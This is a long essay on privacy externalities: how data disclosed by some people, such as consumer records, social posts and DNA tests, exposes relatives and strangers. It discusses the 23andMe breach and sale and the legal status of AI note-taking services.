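### How few volunteers it takes

Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014), in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, call this problem the "tyranny of the minority", because a few people who disclose something take the choice away from the many who don't. Their example is the American retailer Target, which knew that a small number of its customers were pregnant because they had used its baby shower registry. Analysts worked out which purchases set these women apart, then looked for the same purchases in the records of customers who hadn't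 used the registry.

Refusing to share data achieves little because a company can learn about a population from a small sample. If 2,500 randomly chosen people disclose whether they have some condition, the company can estimate how common it is to within about two percentage points, whether the country has five million people or five hundred million. Finding out which purchases are associated with the condition takes more people, but still a tiny share of the population.

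Volunteers are not a random sample. If people who refuse differ from people who agree, a rule learned from the volunteers will fit the others badly. This protects them poorly, because the company may still act on its guesses about them.

A weak point in the argument is that Target could score a customer only if it had a record of her purchases. Someone who always paid cash and carried no loyalty card would have given it very little to match. Refusal can therefore still work when a company tries to apply its rule to a particular person. But people often hand over the data it needs for this without thinking about it, and a shopper can't know that a company will one day infer something from her choice of soap.

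Friends can reveal even more than strangers. In *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity* (2017), Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell studied nearly 31 million posts from 13,905 Twitter users. They grouped the users into 927 networks, each made up of one person and the 15 accounts that person mentioned most. From the words and their order, they estimated an upper limit on how often any program could correctly guess the person's next word.

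The limit on predictive accuracy averaged about 53% using only a person's own earlier posts, and was the same using only posts by eight or nine of her contacts. When Bagrow and colleagues extrapolated to a much larger number of contacts, the limit rose to 61% from the contacts' posts alone and 64% with her own posts added. On these figures, a platform keeps about 95% of the predictive accuracy it could have had for someone who deletes her account.

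The study measured how well a person's next word could be predicted, not her illnesses or her vote, so the 95% figure doesn't mean that her friends reveal 95% of her secrets. A lot of English is predictable whoever writes it. When the researchers replaced the real contacts with strangers, the limit on prediction accuracy still reached 51%. Real contacts added about ten percentage points to that, and the person's own posts added about three more. By this rough estimate, her friends supply three quarters of the predictability that is specific to her, which is still a lot if she has left the platform.

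The best-known case of exposure through friends involves the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. According to Viljoen, 270,000 people downloaded an app called "thisisyourdigitallife", and through them the firm obtained the profiles of about 87 million Facebook users, more than 300 for each person who downloaded it. A broader consent rule could have prevented this, because Facebook knew who the friends were and could have asked them.

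But the firm also used the profiles to train a program that chose which American Facebook users should see which political advertisements. Someone whose friends had all ignored the app could still receive an advertisement picked for people like her. Asking the 270,000 users' friends for consent would have shrunk the training data, but the 270,000 who agreed may well have been enough to train the program.

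### What Nora's data is worth after Mia sells

*Too Much Data* (2019), by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Ali Makhdoumi, Azarakhsh Malekian and Asuman Ozdaglar, models a market in which people sell data that also reveal something about others. In a simple version, a company wants to know a trait of each of two people, Mia and Nora, such as how much each would pay for a flight. Without data, the company can only guess the average. Its uncertainty is measured by the variance, which is the average squared error of that guess.

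If the two traits have a joint normal distribution (the bell curve extended to two quantities) with correlation *ρ*, learning Mia's trait reduces the variance of the company's guess about Nora by a share *ρ*². With a correlation of 0.8, that is 0.64, so the uncertainty left about Nora is

1 − 0.8² = 0.36

Mia's data has removed 64% of the company's uncertainty about Nora, who has sold nothing.

Suppose that complete knowledge of either woman's trait is worth $120 to the company. Mia values her privacy at $50 and Nora values hers at $100, and partial knowledge counts in proportion. Mia sells her data for $50. It also reveals 64% of Nora's trait, so Nora loses $64 worth of privacy without being paid. Refusing to sell her own data would protect only the remaining 36%, so she will accept $36 for it. The company gains another $43.20 from her data, so it buys.

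The company can pay even less if it approaches both women at once. If Mia expects Nora to sell, her own refusal also protects only 36% of her privacy, so she will take $18. Nora expects Mia to sell and will still take $36. The company pays $54 for data whose disclosure costs the two women $150. These prices depend on each woman expecting the other to sell, so Mia and Nora would do better to agree beforehand to sell together or not at all.

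In this example the sale still creates more value than it destroys, since the company gains $240. The low prices mainly affect who benefits. The result is worse if Nora has more to hide.

| | Nora's privacy is worth $100 to her | Nora's privacy is worth $300 to her |
|---|---|---|
| Her loss when Mia sells | $64 | $192 |
| Lowest price she accepts for her own data | $36 | $108 |
| What her own data adds for the company | $43.20 | $43.20 |
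| Outcome | She sells | She refuses, but has already lost $192 |

In the right-hand column, the company gains $196.80 from Mia's data, and the two women lose $242 between them. Each woman has chosen freely what to do with her own data, yet the three parties together are about $45 worse off. Nora would gladly pay Mia not to sell, but she can only do so if she knows who Mia is and if Mia is the only person whose data exposes Nora.

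Few strangers resemble each other as closely as a correlation of 0.8 implies. At 0.3, Mia's data would remove only 9% of the uncertainty about Nora. Companies have data on many people like Mia, though. If ten people correlate at 0.3 with Nora and with one another, their data together remove 24%, and a million such people remove just under 30%. So with weaker correlations, a refusal keeps much more of its value. (An inference can also be welcome. If the "company" is a hospital and the trait is a treatable illness, Mia has done Nora a favour.)

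### Privacy as a public good

Fairfield and Engel (2015), in *Privacy as a Public Good*, describe a similar trap for larger groups. A public good is something people enjoy whether or not they helped provide it, like clean air. Suppose an app gives each of four friends $3 worth of convenience for uploading her contact list, and each upload takes $1 worth of privacy from each of the four, including the uploader. Each friend is $2 better off if she uploads, whatever the others do. All four therefore upload, and each ends up $1 worse off, having gained $3 and lost $4. Fairfield and Engel point out that society gets too little privacy this way even if everyone values it equally strongly.

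*Privacy as a Public Good* is hopeful that groups can protect their privacy together, because people in experiments cooperate much more often than standard economic theory predicts, especially when they can talk to one another or punish those who don't cooperate. Four friends could agree not to install an app that would expose one another's data. It is less clear how this would work for the users of a social network, who don't know one another and would have to organise on a platform that profits from their disclosures. Regan (2016), in *Response to Privacy as a Public Good*, therefore asks for a clearer idea of what counts as a group and for more analysis of the platforms.

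Companies could suffer from this too. Hirsch (2016), in *Privacy, Public Goods, and the Tragedy of the Trust Commons*, compares users' trust to a fishery, which recovers from moderate fishing but can collapse if overfished. A company that holds back alone leaves more trust for its competitors to use up, so even a company that sees the danger may want the law to limit all companies.

socialscience.international's *Privacy As A Public Good* criticises the GDPR for helping individuals to protect their own privacy but ignoring its public side. That is a little unfair, because the law also imposes duties on companies whatever their users have agreed to.

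### Judging a flow of information

If a person's agreement can't settle whether a use of data is acceptable, we need another test, and Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity provides one. She describes a flow of information by five parameters: the person it is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which the information moves. A change in any of them may break the norms of the setting. When a user asks a chatbot about her friend's multiple sclerosis, the sender, the recipient, and the transmission principle all change.

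| Parameter | The friend tells the user | The user tells the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The friend | The friend |
| Sender | The friend | The user |
| Recipient | The user | The company that runs the chatbot |
| Type of information | Diagnosis and symptoms | Diagnosis and symptoms |
| Transmission principle | Confidence between friends | The company's terms of service |

The table also suggests remedies that don't involve asking the friend. A company that deleted the conversation and used it for nothing else would bring the transmission principle closer to confidence, and leaving out the friend's name would change the type of information. (Researchers have also used the five parameters to test language models.)

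Consent is just one possible transmission principle in this scheme. Doctors must report some infectious diseases to health authorities whether or not the patient agrees, and few patients would call that a betrayal. Some norms hold even when everyone involved is willing to break them. A voter generally can't take a friend into the polling booth to watch, because if some voters could prove how they voted, an employer could demand proof from all of them.

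When a technology creates a new flow of information, Nissenbaum starts by presuming that the existing norms should stand, then considers whether the new flow serves the purposes of the setting better. Her scheme is harder to apply to inference. Nobody sends the tattoo company information about Ben's gang membership, so one has to treat the company's guess as if it were a flow, with the company as its source.

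### Rules for companies

Ford (2016), in *Unilateral Invasions of Privacy*, argues that privacy rules should target the outsiders who collect and use information, because the people the information describes almost never make decisions about its collection or use. Cohen (2019), in *Turning Privacy Inside Out*, agrees that notice and consent have failed. She doubts that better notices would help, since people given a long, honest list of possible uses may simply agree to everything. She wants the law to regulate how companies design and operate their systems.

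Regulators can ban a use outright. The European Union's AI Act, for example, forbids using AI at work to infer employees' emotions from their faces or voices, even with their consent, except for medical or safety reasons. A ban like this also protects people whom nobody could have asked for consent.

But a ban covers only what legislators have thought of. This one wouldn't stop the program that predicts resignations from emails, because that program doesn't try to detect emotions. Banning a piece of data is even less reliable than banning a use. Cohen explains that a system barred from using data on race may infer race from purchases of hair products, since machine learning is designed to work around missing information. A law against racial discrimination therefore has to cover the system's decisions as well as its inputs.

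Several legal scholars, whom Viljoen discusses briefly, would instead give companies duties of loyalty like those of a doctor or lawyer. A note-taking company with such a duty couldn't sell employers a program that harms the people whose meetings it learned from. But it is hard to decide to whom the company should be loyal. If it owes the duty only to its user, her colleagues are no safer, and Ben gets no protection because he never dealt with the tattoo company. If it owes the duty to everybody in a recording, it must be loyal both to an employee and to the manager she is complaining about, a conflict that would force a lawyer to drop one of them. A narrower duty seems workable, one that forbids the company to use anybody's words for its own purposes in ways that hurt them.

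Another approach is to make better use of existing duties. *Privacy self-management and the issue of privacy externalities* (2020) recommends stricter enforcement of the GDPR's requirement to build data protection into products and their default settings, and joint responsibility of the kind that Hamburg's regulator found between Meta and people who wear its glasses. Regulators should be sceptical if companies answer that they can't control data so precisely. Shafiq, Figueira and colleagues argue in *The Hypocrisy of Data Governance* that technology companies boast to advertisers of their control over data, but call the same control difficult or impossible when somebody tries to hold them to account.

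### Public control

Viljoen argues for democratic control by comparing two imaginary water suppliers. Both record every use of water in every home, which reveals people's daily habits in detail. Watercorp, a private company, may sell what it learns to insurers and employers. Waterorg, the public authority in a drought-prone area, uses the same data to save water and to share it fairly in a shortage. Under a consent rule, the test for both is whether each household agreed. Viljoen thinks it matters more what the data is used for and whether the people affected had any say in that.

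Consent also does little for Cate, a resident who fears that Waterorg's plans will limit her supply. She can withhold her own data, but Waterorg can estimate her use from similar households nearby. If many residents withhold their data, the plans become less accurate, and the driest and poorest districts suffer most. Viljoen would therefore accept compulsory collection for some public services, if the public had legitimately decided what the data would be used for.

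She is less convinced by data trusts, in which people pool their rights and a trustee negotiates for them. Such trusts often represent only the people who supplied the data, so Adam could join one but Ben could not. The same objection applies to majority voting among the people in a meeting, who have no reason to consider a stranger whom their employer's software will judge later.

### What people would lose

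People can use a right to refuse today, whereas creating a public body to govern data might take decades. Individual rights have also protected large numbers of people. Illinois law requires companies to get a person's consent before collecting her face geometry, and the American Civil Liberties Union sued Clearview AI under this law for gathering more than three billion faceprints from online pictures. A 2022 settlement stopped Clearview from selling its database to most private businesses anywhere in the United States.

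Most critics of consent would keep rights like this one. Viljoen thinks individuals should keep control over biometric identifiers, which would include voiceprints, and have a right not to be singled out from data collected to study populations. Barocas and Nissenbaum take medical research as their model. A patient may still refuse to join a trial, but she is asked for consent only after a review board has decided the trial is worth its risks, and her consent can't make a bad trial acceptable.

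Legislators may accept the criticism of consent without banning harmful uses. The sponsor of California's SB 690, for example, used people's careless clicking as an argument for fewer restrictions on business. A legislature that abolished consent rules before agreeing on which uses to ban would not help Ben, and would leave the people in a recorded meeting with less protection than they have now.

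### Who decides

Under any of these alternatives, somebody else decides which uses of a person's data are acceptable. Cate can refuse Watercorp under a consent rule, but under the alternatives she may have to accept Waterorg. This is worrying because, in Viljoen's own examples, the FBI collected the tattoos and immigration officers bought the location data, and both work for an elected government.

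She answers that democratic control means more than a majority's approval. It has to treat people as equals and pay special attention to minorities, and constitutional limits should restrict what an agency can do to an individual. She is right that many of the scandals involved private companies selling surveillance products to the police, but this shows only that private data markets make the problem worse. A government that wants to find undocumented immigrants can collect data itself, and those people usually can't vote.

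Relying on the norms of a setting has a similar problem, since the norms may be unjust. *Distinguishing Privacy Law* (Angel and Calo, 2024) cites a feminist argument that the idea of marital privacy helped keep battered women under their husbands' power. The woman in *Potter* would have broken a norm of marriage by recording her husband's confession. Nissenbaum's theory can handle this case because she allows values such as justice to override established norms. But people then have to argue about justice, and the five parameters don't settle that argument.

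### Whether these are privacy harms

Angel and Calo make a more basic complaint, that scholars now use the word "privacy" for almost any harm that involves information, such as a test-preparation company charging more in an Asian American neighbourhood, or a landlord rejecting a tenant because of somebody else's criminal record. They think many of these harms concern other values, such as equality, and that calling them all privacy harms can hide what is at stake and send a case to the wrong institution. In the United States, for example, they consider the Justice Department's civil rights lawyers better equipped to deal with discrimination than the Federal Trade Commission, which handles many privacy cases.

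The argument is aimed at the legal scholar Daniel Solove, who has long treated privacy as a loose family of problems, but it also applies to Viljoen's account. One could say that Ben suffers from bad policing. On that view, failing to protect him is no more a defect of consent than failing to detect burglars is a defect of a fire alarm. Consent could then remain a good rule for recording meetings, and other laws could deal with arrests, prices and jobs.

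In *Against Privacy Essentialism*, Solove (2026) replies that narrow definitions do more damage than broad ones. He compares privacy to Wittgenstein's example of games, which resemble one another but have no single feature in common. He argues that if courts, legislators and compliance officers insist on a strict definition, they will overlook serious harms that don't fit it.

Angel and Calo are probably right about Ben, whose complaint is much the same whether the police relied on software or on an officer's memory of tattoos. Their argument weakens Viljoen's position less than Solove's, because she locates the wrong mostly in unequal treatment. But their approach works only where another body of law covers the harm. The woman who lost her promotion can't rely on discrimination law, because intending to resign is not a protected characteristic like race or sex. If the company's privacy officer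 also thinks her case isn't about privacy, the program may go unreviewed.

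## Whether relatives have a claim over a person's DNA data

Nobody could have asked Ben for permission before the police matched his tattoo to Adam's, because nobody knew the software would pick him out. But a man who orders a DNA test usually knows whether he has a sister and how to reach her, and his result reveals far more about her than one man's tattoo reveals about another's. So if anyone else should have a say in what a person discloses about himself, a close relative should.

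### Peter and Carl

In *The Moral Significance of Privacy Dependencies*, the philosophers Munch and Mainz use a case of identical twins to test whether relatives have a claim over a person's DNA data. Peter takes a test from 23andMe, which sells ancestry and health tests to the public, and learns that he has inherited a predisposition to a heart disease. He posts the news on social media, and his twin Carl phones him, furious. Carl took a similar test years ago and told nobody, because anyone who knew his result would also know Peter's. Peter replies that he may share whatever he likes about himself.

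Both men appeal to a right to privacy. Peter's includes the freedom to tell people about himself, and Carl's includes keeping others from learning facts about him. Peter's result reveals something about Carl only to a reader who also knows that the two are identical twins and that identical twins have the same genes. So Carl has a complaint only if privacy protects people against inferences as well as direct disclosure.

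Munch and Mainz deliberately leave open who is right. They argue that even if Carl has a claim, not everyone exposed by another person's data shares it. They start from the philosopher Renée Jorgensen Bolinger's condition that a duty is fair only if the people who bear it can in principle find out what it requires. Suppose Miles is worried about his brother and describes the brother's odd behaviour to a friend, taking care not to mention his health. The friend has read a lot of medical papers and works out what is wrong. If Miles had a duty not to make such inferences possible, he broke it without any way of knowing. The same duty would make other people keep quiet needlessly, when their listeners would never have made the connection.

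They also argue from fairness. Milton tells Miriam where he went on holiday, and she infers something he would rather hide. It seems wrong to treat him as having agreed to that, since he couldn't foresee it. But then it also seems wrong to blame people for inferences about others that they were equally unable to foresee.

Genes are the exception because everyone knows that relatives' genes are linked, and knows that others know it too, so Peter can't plead ignorance. Carl may therefore have a complaint, but this reasoning doesn't give one to every stranger who resembles a person on social media.

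The exception probably doesn't cover everything that genes reveal, though. Most people know that twins are alike and that heart disease runs in families, but far fewer know that a DNA sample can lead the police to a third cousin the customer has never met. On this argument, Peter owes more to Carl than to such a cousin, and he will owe the cousin more as the public learns how the police use DNA. A testing company can't plead ignorance in either case. Munch and Mainz accept that professionals who handle databases must guard against risks well known in their field, and that companies that exploit these links may have duties of their own.

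Munch and Mainz (2023), in *The privacy dependency thesis and self-defense*, argue against a more sweeping view, which they find in the philosopher Carissa Véliz's book *Privacy Is Power*. Véliz argues that nobody has the moral authority to sell their own data, because it contains other people's. Munch and Mainz reply that if she is right, a person who shares his data threatens others without justification, and those others may use proportionate force to stop him. A relative would be allowed to steal his test kit or hack his email. That would be plainly wrong if he needed to know whether he has a potentially lethal disorder that calls for a risky treatment, even if it might seem tolerable when he ordered the test for fun. Any duty he has not to share must therefore give way to a good enough reason.

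Some duties don't justify the use of force. A wife may not lock her husband in to prevent an affair, even though the affair would wrong her. Munch and Mainz answer that people may defend their privacy by force even when they face no further harm, for example by throwing a stone at a stalker who watches them in the shower. The comparison with Peter is weak, because he has a claim to his own test result and the stalker has no claim to what he sees.

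Their illness example does help with the twins, because it separates two things that Peter did. He had a good reason to take a test, given his family's history of heart disease, and he could have told his doctor without telling everybody on social media. Carl's complaint is strong against the post and weak against the test. (Peter could also have limited what others learned, since researchers have designed ways to hide parts of a genome to protect kin.)

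### A daughter's objection in Iceland

In 1998 Iceland's parliament passed an Act that let a private company gather the nation's medical records in one research database. The licence went to the Icelandic arm of deCODE Genetics, an American-registered company. Living people could opt out by notifying the Medical Director of Health, but the Act had no opt-out for the dead, whose records would also be included.

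Guðmundur Ingólfsson died in 1991. In February 2000 the guardian of his teenage daughter Ragnhildur Guðmundsdóttir asked Iceland's Medical Director to keep Guðmundur's records out of the national Health Sector Database. The Medical Director refused a year later because, according to the notes to the original bill, people should not be able to opt out for their dead parents.

In *Ragnhildur Guðmundsdóttir vs. The State of Iceland* (2003), the Icelandic Supreme Court found that a woman could not use her dead father's right to opt out of a national health database, because personal rights end at death under Icelandic law unless a statute provides otherwise. But the court accepted that his records might reveal hereditary traits she shared, which gave her a privacy interest of her own. The state had offered no expert evidence to the contrary.

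That interest allowed her to bring the case, but to win, she also needed to show that the database threatened it. If nobody could tell which record was her father's, nobody could learn anything about her from it, so the outcome depended on how well the Act protected anonymity.

The judges accepted that one-way encryption, which is meant to be irreversible, could be practically unbreakable. But the licence seemed to require it only for identity numbers, while names and exact addresses would be left out. A record could still contain a person's age, municipality, marital status, education, profession and illness. Iceland then had about 288,000 people, and some combination of these details would often be enough to identify somebody. The company could also link the medical records to databases of family trees and genes, and the Act did not define which questions its customers could ask or what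 the answers could contain.

The state argued that committees would supervise the database. The court replied that supervision could not replace clear rules in the statute, because the constitution requires parliament itself to protect privacy. The Act neither gave nor denied a child the right to object, so the judges recognised Ragnhildur's right to do so.

So she won her veto largely because the safeguards were poor, and with better anonymity she might have had nothing to object to. Making a relative's claim depend on anonymity is sensible for medical records, but it gives relatives a stronger claim over DNA, because a long enough stretch of DNA identifies its owner even with every name removed.

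Gertz (2004), in *An analysis of the Icelandic Supreme Court judgement on the Health Sector Database Act*, objects that the court's reasoning sets no limit on who could make a claim. Scientists chose Iceland partly because its people were supposed to be genetically alike. She asks whether, if shared genes are enough for a claim, every Icelander could object to every other Icelander's record. This is her weakest example, because the court was concerned with what the father's record would newly reveal about his daughter, and genes that everyone shares reveal nothing new about anyone in particular.

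Gertz's other examples are harder to answer. A daughter shares as much DNA with a living father as with a dead one, so she could apparently take him to court to make him opt out. A court could reply that a living father can decide for himself, and that Ragnhildur could step in only because her father had died. But then her claim would rest on her father's inability to decide rather than on her own privacy, and the judges had said that she could not act in his place. Gertz also asks about grandchildren, who share a quarter of their DNA with a grandparent, and about nephews and nieces.

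The court didn't have to choose between relatives, because two of the dead man's sons had agreed in writing to the case and there was no sign of any other children. The ruling also didn't interrupt any work, since nobody had started to build the database and the judges doubted anyone would.

The Icelandic scheme also shows that a right to opt out may achieve little. Gertz cites an interview with a young flight attendant who preferred not to learn whether she faced an early, fatal heart attack, and hoped that nobody else would find out. She still didn't plan to opt out, because the whole thing "seemed a bit unreal".

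### Asking two hundred relatives

One could avoid choosing between relatives by asking all of them. Suppose that in each generation of a family, every couple has 2.5 children on average. A person then has about 8 first cousins, 38 second cousins and 188 third cousins. The last figure comes from eight couples of great-great-grandparents. Each couple had 1.5 children besides the person's own ancestor, and each of those children started a line that multiplied by 2.5 three times:

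8 × 1.5 × 2.5³ = 187.5

If a person must get consent from 200 relatives before taking a DNA test, and each relative has an independent 99% chance of agreeing, the chance that all agree is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%.

| Relatives asked | All agree, if each agrees with probability 0.99 | All agree, if each agrees with probability 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 99.5% |
| 50 | 61% | 95% |
| 200 | 13% | 82% |

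If a person needed all 200 relatives to consent to a DNA test, nine tests in ten could go ahead only if no more than about one relative in 1,900 refused. Relatives' answers are not independent, because families talk, so the true chances are somewhat better than this. But the calculation also assumes that the person can find all 200 relatives and that all of them reply.

Asking relatives for consent can itself expose private information. A man who wants a BRCA1 test would have to tell 200 relatives that he thinks he may carry a dangerous variant, which would expose him, and probably his sister, more than the test would. Getting consent from all of his parents, siblings and children is at least feasible, but one brother's refusal could still keep him from learning about an illness that doctors could treat.

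In 1999, a dispute at Virginia Commonwealth University came close to giving one relative a veto over a study. Researchers had mailed adult twins a questionnaire that included questions about their relatives' health. The father of one participant read it and found questions about whether he had suffered from depression or had abnormal genitals. He complained to federal regulators that nobody had asked for his consent. The survey stopped. After reviewing the university's procedures, the regulators suspended its research on human subjects. They thought its review board should have considered whether the relatives whom participants described were also research subjects.

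The father's grievance is easy to understand, because the questions were about his own body and not just the genes he shared with his child. But medicine could hardly function if every such question required the relative's consent. Doctors routinely ask patients whether heart disease or cancer runs in the family without first getting the relatives' permission. The researchers could have dropped the embarrassing questions or removed anything that identified him, and either step would have addressed most of his complaint without giving him control over his child's answers.

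The family of Henrietta Lacks gained a say in how her genome data is used. In 1951, doctors at Johns Hopkins Hospital took cells from her cervical cancer without her consent, and laboratories around the world still grow them under the name HeLa. In March 2013, European researchers published the genome of a HeLa line without asking her family, which exposed some of what her children and grandchildren might have inherited. The researchers took the data down after protests.

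That August, the family reached an agreement with the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Scientists who want the genome data must apply for it, and a working group that includes two family members reviews their requests and advises the NIH director. The family can argue against a use but be outvoted, so relatives take part in the process without each holding a veto, and research can continue.

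The Lacks agreement worked because it covered one famous genome and the family could choose its own representatives. A company with millions of customers cannot set up a committee for each family. Even among the Lackses, two members have to speak for descendants who may disagree, and more distant cousins, who share some of the same DNA, have no say.

### Finding a person through cousins

In forensic genetic genealogy, the police search a commercial DNA database for relatives of a suspect. The Petrie-Flom Center (2025), a health law centre at Harvard, explains that these relatives are often distant, so the police need other public information to build a family tree that should contain the suspect. They then look for people in the tree who fit the crime. The customer's DNA therefore reveals a relative's identity, rather than a medical fact like the one Carl wanted to hide.

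Yaniv Erlich and colleagues estimated in 2018, in *Identity inference of genomic data using long-range familial searches*, how often this would work. They used the DNA of 1.28 million people who had taken consumer tests, and treated people in the database as targets whose relatives they looked for among the rest. For a target of European descent, about 60% of searches found a third cousin or closer relative, and about 15% found a second cousin or closer. A third-cousin match leaves around 850 candidates. Knowing roughly where the target lived, his age to within five years and his sex reduces them to 16 or 17. (Almost all of those are innocent, and the police may look into them too.)

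One study estimated that a database covering only 2% of a population would contain a third cousin of nearly everyone in it. The arithmetic for a person with 188 third cousins helps explain why. If each cousin has a 2% chance of being in the database, the chance that none of them is there is 0.98¹⁸⁸, or about 2%. The police would therefore find a match about 98% of the time, even if one cousin had refused to join. One relative's refusal gives the family almost no protection, yet a rule that every relative must agree would stop most tests even if hardly anybody objected.

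A database's default setting makes a much larger difference. GEDmatch is a free site where people upload results from DNA testing companies to look for relatives. Police used it to identify the Golden State Killer in 2018. In May 2019, after allowing a search in an assault case that its terms did not cover, GEDmatch excluded all users from police searches until they opted in. By that November, about 185,000 of its 1.3 million users had opted in.

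On the simple model above, with 250 million American adults, a database of 1.3 million people contains a third cousin of the target about 62% of the time, and one of 185,000 does about 13% of the time. Most of the users who account for the difference probably never thought about their third cousins, but by doing nothing they together protected those cousins more than any one person's deliberate refusal could have.

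But GEDmatch could not guarantee the protection. Within months, a Florida judge gave a detective a warrant to search the whole database, including the data of people who had not opted in.

In the investigation of the murders of four University of Idaho students in November 2022, the FBI used DNA from a knife sheath to search for the killer's relatives. According to evidence that emerged in court, it searched both GEDmatch and MyHeritage, although MyHeritage's terms barred police use. Under US Justice Department policy, investigators were supposed to use only databases that warn their customers about police searches. In 2025 the trial judge refused to exclude the evidence, finding that the defendant, Bryan Kohberger, had no privacy interest in DNA left at the scene. Kohberger then pleaded guilty. The MyHeritage customers had a better claim than he did, since they had been told that the police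 would not search their data, but they had no part in the trial.

The police can also look for relatives in their own records through familial searching, which compares DNA from a crime scene with a databank of offenders. A near match may point to an offender's brother or son. Two men whose brothers were in New York's databank challenged the rules that allowed this. The state's highest court upheld the rules in October 2023, ruling that the state agency had the power to make them. Siblings of offenders cannot opt out of such a databank, and because it contains a disproportionate number of Black people, the searches disproportionately affect Black families.

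Maryland's 2021 law on genetic genealogy relies mostly on restricting the police. They need a judge's approval, may use the method only for serious crimes such as murder and rape, and may search only databases that tell their users about police access. If they want a sample from a relative to fill in the family tree, they normally need that relative's informed consent, though a judge can let them collect it secretly if asking would endanger the investigation. The other relatives whom the sample exposes have no say, but the crime limit and the judge's approval protect them without the police needing to know who they are.

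### A breach that spread through relatives

23andMe's DNA Relatives feature showed customers who opted in a list of other customers related to them. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation into a data breach at 23andMe* (2025), carried out with Britain's regulator, describes how an attacker exploited it. Between April and September 2023, the attacker used passwords stolen from other websites to get into 18,222 accounts whose owners had reused them. Through DNA Relatives, those accounts gave the attacker access to the data of almost seven million customers, more than 380 for each account.

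For people whose own accounts stayed secure, the exposed data could include their name, birth year, location, profile picture and ethnic origin. They had agreed to share these details only with genetic relatives, but a thief who logged in with a relative's password could see them too. Even a customer with a strong password therefore depended on her relatives to keep their own accounts secure.

The regulators blamed the company for not requiring a second login step, such as a code. It had wanted to keep login easy, and fewer than 22% of customers had chosen that step or a similar protection. A weak login endangered hundreds of relatives as well as its owner, which is a good argument for requiring the second step from everyone who used DNA Relatives instead of leaving the choice to each customer. The company did require it of all customers about a month after it confirmed the breach.

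### Selling thirteen million people's DNA

23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, and lawsuits over the breach were a large part of its trouble. Its customers' data was its most valuable asset, and a buyer could change how the company used it, including whether it helped the police with genealogy searches. The Petrie-Flom Center urged scrutiny on that last point. In a 2025 letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee, law professors warned that the possible sale had highlighted gaps in genetic privacy law.

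The court appointed Neil Richards, a law professor, as consumer privacy ombudsman to advise on the sale. His report was more than 200 pages long, according to Loeb & Loeb's *23andMe Bankruptcy* (2025). He could not conclude with certainty that the sale was consistent with the company's promises or state law. He recommended asking every customer for separate consent before transferring their data, or at least before the buyer used it.

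In June 2025, Judge Brian Walsh of the US Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri approved the sale of 23andMe without fresh consent from its customers (*In re 23andMe Holding Co.*). The buyer, for $305 million, was TTAM Research Institute, a non-profit corporation led by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki. Five states still objected. Their laws require a testing company to get a customer's express consent before it transfers genetic data to another person or, in California, to a third party.

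The parties had designed the deal around those laws. 23andMe would move the data to a new, wholly owned subsidiary, then sell the subsidiary to TTAM. Walsh reasoned that a company's own subsidiary was not another person under those laws, because otherwise a company would need millions of signatures to reorganise itself. The sale then changed who owned the company holding the data, and the state laws did not regulate that.

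Walsh also thought that a consent requirement would achieve nothing, because the company could have reached the same result through a reorganisation plan that needed no consent. That would have cost perhaps $20 million more, and TTAM's additional promises, such as not sharing personal data with insurers, would not have applied. This argument is persuasive when the buyer has the same founder, staff and privacy policy as the seller. Walsh did not decide the objections to a sale to the runner-up, the drug company Regeneron, but he noted that the state laws might still prevent a company from moving data to an affiliate that sells drugs.

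Texas law gives a person a property right in her DNA sample and test results, with the right "to exercise exclusive control" over them. The state also argued, therefore, that any disclosure without her express agreement violated her property right. Walsh answered that 23andMe was selling only its own interest, so a Texan would still own whatever she had owned before the sale. He added that exercising control requires action, just as an air-traffic controller must give an order to change a plane's course. A Texan could refuse at the start or delete her account later, but she could not require the company to ask for her consent.

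On this reading, owning one's DNA data amounts to having a veto, and silence counts as consent. About 1.9 million customers deleted their accounts between the bankruptcy filing and the hearing, leaving about 13 million. Some of those who remained were content, while others had lost their passwords, ignored the emails or died.

Property is an even weaker basis for relatives' claims. Peter and Carl can each own his own sample and test report, but they can't both have exclusive control over the sequence that appears in the two reports. Under the Texas law, each would own the results of his own test, so Carl would have no property claim against Peter's post. If the law gave Carl one, Peter would need his brother's permission to use a report he had paid for.

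California tried to stop the 23andMe sale. Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Sale to Proceed as California Continues Appeal* reports that a federal district judge refused to block it, doubting that the state could show any harm to its people. The federal appeals court also refused to halt the sale, according to *23andMe wins Eighth Circuit decision allowing sale to move forward* by Paul, Weiss, the company's lawyers. The sale closed in July 2025, and California dropped its appeal the following month.

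In May 2026 California sued 23andMe's successor, Chrome Holding, over the breach, which affected 855,541 Californians according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sues Chrome Holding Co., Formerly Known as 23andMe* (2026). In July, Walsh ruled that the bankruptcy plan barred the state from seeking money, though it could still seek other remedies. Insurance Journal's *California Cannot Seek Damages From 23andMe Successor Over 2023 Data Breach* (2026) also reports that he had already approved $46.75 million for customers' claims, which is less than $7 for each person affected by the breach. A customer's sister who never signed up cannot claim any of that money, even if the attacker took raw DNA data that reveals her genetic risks.

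Walsh's ruling on the sale considered relatives only as heirs of dead customers. According to The Record, customers had told the ombudsman how hard it was to delete a dead relative's account. The ombudsman proposed letting the next of kin delete the data, and ending permission for research at death unless the customer had chosen to donate her data to science. Walsh recommended this to TTAM but did not require it, because he had little evidence about the company's existing practice. If TTAM adopts the proposal, it will have to decide what to do when relatives disagree, a question that Ragnhildur's brothers did not raise in the Icelandic case. One child may want a dead mother's data deleted while another needs it to find out whether he has inherited her disease.

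## Whether an AI recording service is a tool or another listener

Like most relatives exposed by a DNA test, most people whose voices reach an AI note-taker never deal with the company that runs it. Only the meeting's host signed up. Whether the host's consent is enough often depends on whether a court treats the service as the host's tool, like a tape recorder, or as a separate listener, in which case the others may have to consent too.

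Many of the lawsuits rely on section 631 of the California Penal Code, which is separate from the state's ban on recording confidential conversations. It forbids tapping a telephone line, learning the contents of a message in transit without every party's consent, or using what was learned that way. It also covers anyone who helps or employs the listener, so a restaurant that hires an AI phone service could be liable along with the service. But it exempts the parties to the conversation, and an AI service that counts as part of one party is exempt too.

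### The tape recorder and the second auditor

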